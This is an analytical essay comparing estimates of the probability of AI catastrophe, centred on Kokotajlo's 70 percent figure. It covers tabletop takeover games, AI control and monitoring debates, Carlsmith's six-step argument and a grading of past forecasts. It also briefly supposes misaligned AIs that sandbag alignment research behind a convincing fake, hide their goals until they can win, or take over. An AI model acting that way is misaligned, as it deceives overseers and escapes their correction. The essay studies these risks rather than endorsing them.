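Kokotajlo told Steven Bartlett in July 2026 that the estimate applied "if things don't change". If that means the companies keep racing, his entry for it is 90 percent. Including the futures in which the leader burns its lead lowers the figure only to about 83 percent. So the 70 percent looks more like his overall forecast, with some allowance for governments changing course, than his estimate for a world where they don't. Counting other catastrophes would raise the risk in an unchanged world further.

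Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 tabletop exercises that give some support to the 90 percent. In these games, people play governments, companies and AIs. He told 80,000 Hours that the games usually end with AIs that could easily take over if they were misaligned, because the players in human roles have given them more and more control to beat each other. In one game, the AIs at several companies recommended a pause, but the players running the companies told them to go faster.

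But the person playing the AIs decides whether they are misaligned, so the exercises are evidence about how people would behave in a race, not about whether alignment would fail. If misaligned AIs nearly always win, a 90 percent takeover risk means at least a 90 percent chance that the AIs are misaligned. That is a much stronger claim than that companies will be reckless, and running more exercises can't establish it.

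### What moves the total

Making the race less likely helps much only if something much safer replaces it. On Lifland's figures, moving 10 points of probability from the race to the verified slowdown lowers the total by 4.7 points, while moving them to burning the lead lowers it by 1.5. Moving all of the race's probability to burning the lead would lower the total from 61 percent to about 55, and moving it all to the slowdown would lower the total to about 41.

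Under Lifland's risk estimates, the probability of takeover alone would reach 70 percent only if the race were about 80 percent likely, and none of the authors thinks it is. Anyone who accepts his estimates and wants to defend a 70 percent figure therefore has to count other catastrophes too.

Easier alignment lowers the risk on every course. If each of Lifland's risks were half as large, the total would be about 30 percent, even if governments and companies acted no differently.

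Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also co-wrote AI 2040, disagrees with Kokotajlo much more about the risk of takeover than about politics. Greenblatt thinks a race is 28 percent likely, and Kokotajlo thinks it is 30 percent likely. But Greenblatt puts the takeover risk in a race at 45 percent, compared with Kokotajlo's 90, and the risk if the leader burns its lead at about 20 percent, compared with Kokotajlo's 70.

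Replacing Kokotajlo's odds for the race with Greenblatt's changes Kokotajlo's total by less than a percentage point. Replacing his risks with Greenblatt's lowers it to about 29 percent, if Greenblatt thinks regulation and sabotage are about as risky as burning the lead, and if the slowdown carries the lowest risk any author gave it. The two men worked on the same scenario and expect much the same from governments, but their totals can differ by about 40 points because Kokotajlo thinks alignment is much harder.

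### The risk that a slowdown leaves

Even under Plan A, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he compared this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. (With one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, the risk is about 17 percent.) He still recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

The 15 percent figure is a little odd because it is lower than every takeover risk the authors gave for the same plan in the supplement. A "total catastrophe" may be a narrower event than a takeover, since people could survive a takeover, or he may have been speaking loosely.

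Kokotajlo's main worry about Plan A is that regulators would mistake a dangerous system for a safe one and approve it. He thinks this is most likely early on, when they have had the least time to learn. His next worry is that the agreement breaks down. About ten of the tabletop exercises began with the two countries already interested in a deal. These went much better on average, but a few still failed. In one, the countries restricted computing power but couldn't see what anyone used it for, and alignment research made little progress. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over.

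The remaining risk under Plan A hardly affects Kokotajlo's total, because he doesn't expect anyone to adopt the plan. The interview's introduction gives the authors' odds for Plan A "or something like it" as 5 to 20 percent, slightly higher than in the supplement. Even with a 20 percent chance of adoption, a 15 percent risk under the plan adds only 3 points. If the slowdown had a 50 percent chance, and the other courses became proportionally less likely, the reconstructed total would fall from 70 percent to about 50, or to about 45 using the 15 percent risk.

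Greenblatt (2025) had earlier made a similar comparison in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, which arranges plans by how much political will they need. He estimates that the risk of AI takeover ranges from 7 percent, with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, to 75 percent, with almost no dedicated effort. A researcher's p(doom) can therefore vary this widely depending on what he expects people to do, even if his view of the technology stays the same.

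Greenblatt's plan letters don't correspond exactly to those in AI 2040. His 7 percent for Plan A is well below 19 percent, the lowest figure any author gave for AI 2040's version. Either he became more pessimistic in between, or AI 2040 describes a less thorough slowdown.

The two men may also recommend different things because their numbers differ. Greenblatt estimates that burning the lead instead of racing removes about 25 points of risk, and that a full slowdown removes at most 13 more. He concluded in 2025 that most effort should go into the modest plans, where a company's own staff and leaders can make the difference. Kokotajlo estimates that burning the lead removes about 20 points, but that a slowdown removes another 40 to 55. If he is right, most of the risk would remain even if a company did its best without a treaty.

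### The six steps of 2021

Kokotajlo came closer to a calculation of his own in 2021, when he reviewed a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith divided the argument into six steps and asked reviewers for the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. Two years later, a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, answered the same questions, and Carlsmith reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

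| Step, by 2070 | Kokotajlo | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI that can make and carry out plans becomes feasible | 77% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 75% | 40% | 58% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 90% | 65% | 25% |
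| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 95% | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 98% | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 44% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate given | 65% | 5% | 1% |

The product of Kokotajlo's answers is

0.77 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 44%,

but his overall estimate was 65 percent. In a comment under Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he explained that he was more pessimistic than the product because of the multiple-stage fallacy. This is the mistake of splitting a claim into many steps, giving each a cautious-looking probability, and ending up with a product that is far too low. Another comment there points out that ten needless steps at 99 percent each are enough to bring an estimate down to about 90 percent.

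A small correction to each answer is enough to produce the 21-point gap. Kokotajlo's six answers average about 87 percent (using the geometric mean, because the answers are multiplied). If they averaged 93 percent, their product would be 65 percent. The superforecasters' overall estimate was also several times the product of their answers, although that is partly because the product of a group's typical answers needn't match its typical overall estimate.

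Kokotajlo's estimate rose from 65 percent in 2021 to 70 percent in 2024, but he may have become less worried about what happens once the necessary AI arrives. The 2021 figure had a deadline, and he gave only a 77 percent chance that such AI would be feasible by then. Dividing 65 by 77 gives a risk of about 84 percent if it was feasible in time. The 70 percent has no deadline, so if he thinks such AI is nearly certain to arrive eventually, the comparable risk is now only slightly above 70 percent.

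Kokotajlo and the superforecasters mostly agree on the first three steps of the argument, whose probabilities multiply to 52 percent for him and 42 percent for them. They disagree on the last three, which multiply to 84 percent for him and half a percent for them. The superforecasters found it plausible that companies would have strong reasons to build AI that is hard to align, but very unlikely that it would then escape correction and disempower everyone.

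Kokotajlo challenged Carlsmith on much the same point in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the 2021 post that shared the report. Carlsmith's numbers implied only about a 10 percent chance that such AI would disempower humanity, even if it was possible to build and there were strong incentives to do so. Kokotajlo found this far too confident, given how badly the world handles simpler problems that are already killing people. He thought similar reasoning would have put the chance of nuclear winter in the twentieth century below 10 percent, but he believed the real risk was higher.

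Carlsmith replied that alignment might not be very hard by the time anyone could build these systems, and that his estimate didn't rest on a general faith in human caution. The nuclear comparison doesn't help much in deciding between the two views, because nobody knows how likely nuclear winter was either.

### Counting timelines twice

The 2021 table gives timelines their own line, but in the sum over courses they instead affect the other numbers. Early automation of AI research makes every course more dangerous. It also makes a race more likely, because governments have less time to agree on a slowdown. Raising the 70 percent from that sum because AI is coming soon would therefore count the same fact twice.

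Kokotajlo argued in 2021 that short timelines raise the risk. He told Carlsmith that he put the chance of such AI arriving by 2035 at about 60 percent, and the chance of catastrophe if it did at about 50 percent. Multiplying the two gives a 30 percent chance of catastrophe from early arrival alone. If it did arrive that early, he expected few or no warning shots (accidents bad enough to alarm people but not to end in disaster), a faster jump to much more capable systems, and institutions no more competent than during the Covid pandemic. He conceded that whether the systems would try to deceive people did not depend on when they arrived.

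Carlsmith rejected the 50 percent. He expected warning shots whether the AI came before or after 2035, and didn't think an early arrival implied a fast jump afterwards. If he is right, the risk depends less on the date and there is less to double-count.

If Kokotajlo is right, ignoring the connection can make the total too low. Suppose, for illustration, that AI is equally likely to arrive early or late. If it arrives early, a race is 80 percent likely and has a 90 percent risk. If it arrives late, a race is 40 percent likely and has a 50 percent risk. The race then contributes

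½ × 80% × 90% + ½ × 40% × 50% = 46%.

Multiplying the average chance of a race, 60 percent, by its average risk, 70 percent, gives only 42 percent. This is too low because races are both more likely and more dangerous when AI arrives early.

The 2026 figures have a practical version of this problem. Lifland assumes that each course begins in early 2029, but Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he sees a 50 percent chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. So in half of the futures he expects, the intelligence explosion may start before anyone has tried the slowdown. That would be a good reason to lower the odds of the slowdown and raise the total, unless Kokotajlo had already allowed for it when he chose his odds.

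## Those who put the risk much lower or higher

Ryan Greenblatt's estimate is much lower than Kokotajlo's, mainly because he thinks alignment is easier. Some other critics doubt that fast progress inside a laboratory would soon give AI much power outside it. Others accept most of Kokotajlo's story but think the worst outcomes are less likely than he does, and a few think he is too hopeful.

### AI as a normal technology

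*AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known alternative to AI 2027, came out in the same month, April 2025, from the Knight First Amendment Institute. In it, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his collaborator Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They give no probability of catastrophe, because they think such numbers have no sound basis.

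They argue that a better AI model changes the world slowly, because companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange themselves around them. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric power gained little at first. The gains took about 40 years, because the owners had to redesign their buildings around the production line and change how they hired and trained workers. Progress is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers had to test each improvement on real roads before they could safely expand.

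Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence alone brings much power. People have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors but can do far more, because they have better knowledge and tools, and AI is one more tool. Some tasks also involve so much chance that extra intelligence soon stops helping. The two men predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, a superintelligence couldn't talk officials into surrendering, although AI 2027 argues that an ordinary lobbyist's skill would be enough.

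The forecasting half of that prediction already looks shaky. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that an AI model matched superforecasters on a standard test in July 2026, only 15 months after the prediction. But the model did not outperform them, and Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind teams of forecasters with simple software.

Their third argument is that the best safety measures are outside the model. Training a model to refuse bad requests offers limited protection, because a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for advertising or fraud. Email filters, strict limits on what each system can access, monitoring and automatic shut-offs do more, and they expect such measures to contain misaligned systems too. They also expect companies to try out a system on unimportant work first. If a robot stole paperclips because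 someone had told it to fetch them quickly, its owners would shut it down long before it ran anything important. A deceptive system might behave well until it had power, but they regard this as an engineering problem that developers can work on by examining the system's internals and using other AI systems to look for deception.

Narayanan and Kapoor most firmly reject the step in which people hand over power to AIs. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference speech, Narayanan said that a future in which AIs own companies and hire and fire people would already be catastrophic, whether or not the AIs were aligned. He thinks people can prevent it through politics. Kokotajlo could agree that nobody should hand over that much power and still predict that people will, because anyone who refuses will lose to competitors who do it. Narayanan and Kapoor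 point out that regulation has often ended races to cut corners on safety in ordinary industries. But they explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, and war is one of Kokotajlo's main reasons for expecting the handover.

Kokotajlo's team, the AI Futures Project, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious ones. Hospitals may take years to approve a diagnostic tool, but in one study 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The adopters who matter most in AI 2027 are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. The team also saw no reason why intelligence should be limited to the level of the best humans. It added that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed can't be a fundamental limit on how fast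 a system can learn.

The doctors are a weak example, since a doctor who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion is still in charge. The point about AI companies is much stronger, because the acceleration Kokotajlo fears only requires those companies to use AI in their own research, and they face few of the obstacles that slow down a hospital.

The team agreed that outside safety controls can work for AI systems near human level, but doubted that they would hold against a far more capable opponent. An intelligence agency with excellent computer security still has to make sure its own staff aren't working for the enemy, and the team thinks the same is true of a company that employs superintelligent AIs.

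The two sides later found that they agreed on a good deal, and in November 2025 they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that AI would not be normal if systems that could do virtually everything top humans do arrived within a decade. Kokotajlo and his co-authors accepted that AI is broadly a normal technology until such systems arrive. Both sides said that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They still disagreed about whether such powerful AI could be developed in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would need long experience of the real world.

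The two men had written in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't "seem particularly hard". They also thought that AI systems improving themselves would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the systems. They have since paid the possibility more attention. Narayanan has singled out fully automated self-improvement as the point at which people could lose control of AI, and suggested regulating it. In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards such self-improvement. They still regard alignment as only one defence among many.

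Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. Narayanan and Kapoor now partly agree with Kokotajlo about where AI is heading but agree with him very little about how fast it will get there.

### What the expert panel forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. In May and June 2026, for its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute asked the panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population (over 800 million people) within five years. In September it put a similar question to four leading AI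 models. The table gives the median answers.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, overall | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' 0.3 percent is hard to compare with Kokotajlo's 70 percent because his figure has no deadline. Even in AI 2027, the killing doesn't start until 2030. Their 5 percent forecast for 2100 is a fairer comparison, but it covers a different event. It leaves out takeovers and permanent dictatorships that most people survive, which Kokotajlo probably counts, and includes disasters from which civilisation would recover, which he may not count. If, for illustration, half of his 70 percent is for mass death this century, his figure for the panel's event would be 35 percent,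 still seven times the experts' figure.

Some of that gap comes from timelines. Experts on the panel gave a median of 2050 for AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. But in the survey they also estimated the risk assuming rapid progress, meaning AI by 2030 that can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. That assumption is close to Kokotajlo's own forecast, yet it only doubles their median risk estimate for 2100, to 10 percent. Most of the panel must therefore also reject a later step in his argument.

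Some forecasters disagreed because they expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, so the panel does expect warnings. Kokotajlo argued in 2021 that there would be few or no such warnings if powerful AI came early. The panel's view seems reasonable for accidents and crude misuse, but it is less reassuring about a system that hides its goals until it can win.

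Expert forecasts can vary greatly with the threshold for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study from late 2025, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, but a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic.

A median also doesn't show how much experts disagree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people with opposing views. The worried group, all AI experts, gave a 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. Kokotajlo's 70 percent is far above even the worried group's estimate, although it covers more outcomes.

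### Similar fears, lower numbers

Scott Alexander helped to write AI 2027, but his own p(doom) is about 20 percent. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog, breaks his views into separate probabilities. The 20 percent is his estimate that the first AIs people can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If those AIs don't, he gives a further 30 percent chance that human potential is permanently curtailed in some other way, for example by partly misaligned AIs, a terrible regime or a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. Adding the two gives

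20% + 0.8 × 30% = 44%.

This sum is much closer to the class of outcomes that Kokotajlo has described. The two co-authors therefore seem to be about 26 points apart, not 50. (The match isn't perfect. Alexander's figures assume no international pause, for instance.)

Alexander disagrees with Kokotajlo about whether AI can help solve alignment in time. He suggests that the least intelligent AI able to solve the problem might be no smarter than the best human researchers, since a company could run millions of copies of it for the equivalent of centuries. If such an AI arrives before any that people can't stop, it could make the later ones safe. A misaligned AI might fail at the work on purpose, but Alexander points out that it would also want its successor to share its goals, so it would have to do good alignment research in secret while showing people a convincing fake. He thinks people would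 have a fair chance of catching that.

Kokotajlo accepts that automated researchers could solve alignment, but only if people can trust them, and he doubts that companies will take the time to make sure. Alexander's own uncertainty weakens his reply. He writes that he may be more optimistic than most specialists because he doesn't understand their techniques well enough to see the flaws.

Researchers inside the companies share some of these fears. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes him accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon gave no probability in those remarks. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance that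 AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, although he considers the risk from existing models low.

Hubinger's figure may be closer to Kokotajlo's than it looks, because it is a minimum and covers only extinction within ten years. In Paul Christiano's 2023 estimates, the chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future was more than twice the chance that most people die. If the same ratio held for Hubinger, his figure for that broader risk would be above 20 percent within ten years, and later decades would add to it. Hubinger doesn't reject any step in Kokotajlo's argument in his short post. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

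In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to how the scenario ends. He accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence arrives quickly. But he points out that in the scenario one side's AI becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though medicine makes astonishing advances in the same few years. A world with medicine that good could presumably clean its air, detect new germs early and treat infections quickly, so killing nearly everyone with a biological weapon would be much harder. Buterin makes similar points about hacking and persuasion. For example, people could have their own AI systems to warn them when another system was manipulating them.

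Buterin's argument is a good objection to the particular way people die in AI 2027, but a weaker one to the takeover itself. By then, officials rely on the misaligned AIs for advice, and the American and Chinese systems have made a deal, so the AIs designing the defences would be on the attacker's side. His argument is strongest if many independent groups have capable AI that they can trust, which is one reason he doesn't want a single company or country to hold all the power. He still thinks slower progress would be safer.

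### Near certainty, on one condition

At the other extreme, Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put his p(doom) at 99.99 percent, according to Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The best-known argument for near certainty comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, it will almost certainly kill everyone. They think people can still avoid this by not building it.

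Like Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky and Soares think that training can reward good behaviour and still produce goals that nobody intended. They compare this with evolution, which gave humans a taste for sweetness because sugar provided energy. People then invented sweeteners with no calories, which nobody could have predicted from evolution's "goal" of survival and reproduction. They argue that a superintelligence would have similarly strange goals. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so the superintelligence would take the resources that people need to live.

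They also argue that developers get only one real attempt. Developers can test their methods on AIs too weak to take over, but the methods then have to work the first time on an AI that could. Engineers struggle even with space probes, which they also can't repair after launch but understand far better than AI. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect AI to do the alignment research either, because they think a system clever enough to solve the problem would already be dangerous.

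Kokotajlo agrees with much of this, including the danger of failures that stay hidden until too late. He puts the risk of takeover in a full race at 90 percent, close to Yudkowsky and Soares's near certainty. They differ much more about a slowdown, because he puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at only about 15 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the work altogether, because they don't think a few more years with present methods would be enough. They reject the hopeful scenario in his argument, in which people find the flaws in a system and build a safer one.

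Yudkowsky and Soares's argument explains well why training might produce the wrong goals. It is weaker as a reason for near certainty, because developers can examine and correct a model during training, whereas nothing did this during evolution. In his post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander lists some evidence against near certainty. Language models already understand human values quite well and mostly seem friendly, and training a model on one kind of good or bad behaviour can change how it behaves much more widely. This gives some hope that good behaviour will carry over to new situations. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that friendly behaviour in a weak system shows little about what a superintelligence would do.

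### The four disagreements

Kokotajlo sees an even chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. Alexander's median for AI that could do 90 percent of office and other knowledge work is 2034, and he thinks people could still stop it for about ten years after that. He favors Eli Lifland's later dates partly because Kokotajlo's depend on a long argument that scarce computing power won't hold research back. The LEAP experts expect AGI later still, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the economy will need decades to adapt. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on a date.

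**Company behaviour.** Coxon says that neither of his former employers is acting responsibly, much as Kokotajlo said of OpenAI in 2024. Hubinger believes Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Alexander puts the chance that the first unstoppable AIs want to eliminate humanity at 20 percent, but he would put it at 50 percent if companies did only as much for safety as ordinary commercial incentives encourage. Narayanan and Kapoor think those incentives often work, particularly with regulation behind them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they note that Waymo was more careful than rival self-driving companies Cruise and Uber and also did better commercially. They concede that social media companies had much weaker incentives to be safe.

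**The chance of slowing down.** Alexander gives a 40 percent chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause before it is too late. AI 2040 gave a verified slowdown only 3 to 15 percent, but that slowdown would have to start in early 2029, and Alexander's later dates leave more time for a deal. The median LEAP expert gives a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union restricts the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, which would be a much smaller step. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands because they fear it would concentrate power and weaken everyone else's defences.

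**The difficulty of alignment.** Yudkowsky and Soares think present methods have almost no chance of aligning a superintelligence. Kokotajlo thinks the problem is solvable, but probably not in the time companies will allow. Alexander thinks automated researchers will more likely than not solve it in time, and that a good team with years to work would lower p(doom) by 20 percentage points compared with a rushed one. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think safety should depend on solving it. If outside controls keep working as AI improves, a takeover could be avoided even if alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

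## Whether a number like this can be trusted

Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from well below 1 percent to 99.99 percent, though the people who give them have mostly heard the same arguments. Scribner reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who has given an estimate himself, told CNN in August 2026 that "anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess". If he is right, the difference between Kokotajlo's 70 percent and an estimate of 30 percent may not matter much.

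Governments do hear these estimates, however. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project.

### The case against any figure

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to remain a normal technology, set out the fullest objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They think nobody can justify these probabilities well enough for a government to act on them, though they don't object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events.

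A car insurer justifies its figures by counting past accidents among similar drivers. Its choice of which drivers are similar might change the answer by 20 percent or so, which is good enough for insurance. An AI takeover has no such set of past cases. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither shows how likely people are to build superintelligence or to lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far wouldn't help either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that this would probably give a tiny risk, but only for today's technology.

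A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers can work out how often large impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have recorded. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how much dust would darken the sky. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI companies and governments will behave. One can rebuild Kokotajlo's 70 percent from his other estimates, but those are judgements too.

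A forecaster's track record is little help in judging their forecasts of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor show this with a thought experiment about two forecasters. The first knows the true probability of every event, and the second is just as good except that she never goes below 1 percent, even for one-in-a-million events. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster would score higher.

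This last argument is strongest against people who say 1 percent when the truth may be far lower. It is weaker against Kokotajlo, because if he gave 70 percent to a hundred events and only five happened, anyone could see that he was badly wrong. But there is only one event of this kind, and if it is extinction, nobody will be alive to check his estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that careful people disagree widely. In a months-long tournament in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute paid AI experts and superforecasters to persuade one another. The median AI expert still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more, and another quarter gave 0.25 percent or less. The written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

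### Why people give numbers anyway

Molly Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities are useful for policy even when the event is unique. They let people track who makes accurate predictions about AI and can be used alongside scenarios and forecasts in words.

Numbers also show where people disagree. Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt would both say that a race to build superintelligence is very dangerous. Only their figures for the risk of takeover, 90 and 45 percent respectively, show that Kokotajlo is much more worried. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. They take this as evidence that people interpret the same number very differently. But without the number,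 nobody would have known how large a risk she had in mind.

A decision about AI risk usually implies a probability, even when the people making it refuse to give one. Suppose a safety rule would halve the risk of a catastrophe that would do 100 times as much harm as the rule. The rule is worth having if the risk without it is above 2 percent. A government that rejects the rule because it expects more harm than benefit is acting as if the risk is lower than that.

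Narayanan and Kapoor make a judgement of this kind themselves when they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied under their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it.

They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom, since a government owes the public reasons it can explain. That is a sensible rule about who has to prove what, but it doesn't make the risk any smaller. They are right that a policymaker should not treat "70 percent" as a measurement. It is better to read it as Kokotajlo's way of saying he thinks catastrophe is clearly more likely than not and still far from certain.

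### What he predicted in 2021

Many people give Kokotajlo's guess more weight than other people's because of his essay *What 2026 looks like*, published more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that the essay could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years", and in *Introducing Plan A* he referred to Kokotajlo's "eerie accuracy". Alexander isn't a neutral judge, because he worked on both of Kokotajlo's later scenarios.

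The table lists the essay's main predictions. Most of the verdicts come from *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview in which Collier and Kokotajlo went through the essay year by year.

| Year | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn language models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | Right |
| 2023 | Training the biggest models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and revenue covers this within about a year | Largely right |
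| 2024 | The United States and China fight over chips, with export controls | Right, but the controls came in 2022 |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong; the shortage got worse |
| 2024 | Hype fades and chatbots gain users more slowly | Wrong |
| 2024 | AI propaganda becomes widespread and effective | Mostly wrong, as far as anyone can tell |
| 2025 | AI plays Diplomacy, a game of negotiation, as well as human experts | Happened in 2022, if opponents didn't know it was an AI |
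| 2025 | Developers focus on having models work for longer, in organised groups, instead of making them bigger | Right |
| 2025 | Researchers set traps to see whether AIs will act treacherously, and the results are confusing | Right |
| 2026 | AI assistants finally work for serious tasks | Right |
| 2026 | The assistants come from training language models on games | Wrong; companies used maths, coding and web research |
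| 2026 | The internet splits into separate territories for different ideologies | Wrong |

This is an impressive list for 2021. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had asked what the obvious next step would be for existing technology, and that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years". He had written in the essay that he fully expected the world to diverge from it quickly.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a more systematic grading, rates 19 of 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 as fully correct, 9 as partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 as wrong. The fully correct share falls from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague.

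Another grader could easily have reached a different total. Kokotajlo predicted in the essay that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024. The 2025 grading calls this one of his most impressive predictions, while Collier counts it as a miss because companies did train some bigger ones.

For comparison, the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 of them, or 48 percent, as full hits. Kokotajlo got 54 percent with predictions up to three years ahead, while the report predicts only one year ahead. But some of his predictions were as easy as "the hype is building".

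Kokotajlo's mistakes matter more here than his average accuracy, because the 70 percent depends heavily on how companies and governments will behave, and he has been worse at predicting social developments than technical ones. In the 2025 grading of his predictions, he had somewhat underestimated what AI would be able to do but was too pessimistic about society. He had expected that by 2026 AI propaganda would have left the American government gridlocked and the public closed off in a few big ideological camps. He told Collier that he used to explain this error by saying that governments and companies had been slower to use AI for bad purposes than he feared, but that he was no longer sure why he had been wrong.

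### How AI 2027 has done so far

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay turned out well, but judging him by it could be misleading. Many people made predictions about AI that year, and readers in 2026 naturally remember the best ones. AI 2027 is a fairer test, because people were already watching him when he published it.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the things they could measure had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. One of the clearest misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software problems. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. The revenue prediction was more successful, with OpenAI making about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. They had expected the leading American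 company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the lead was two months at most.

Other forecasters made some of the same mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of predictions for the year. According to the AI Futures Project, the respondents were also too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, expecting 88 percent by the end of the year when the real figure was 81. They did much worse on the AI companies' combined revenue, predicting only about half of the actual total.

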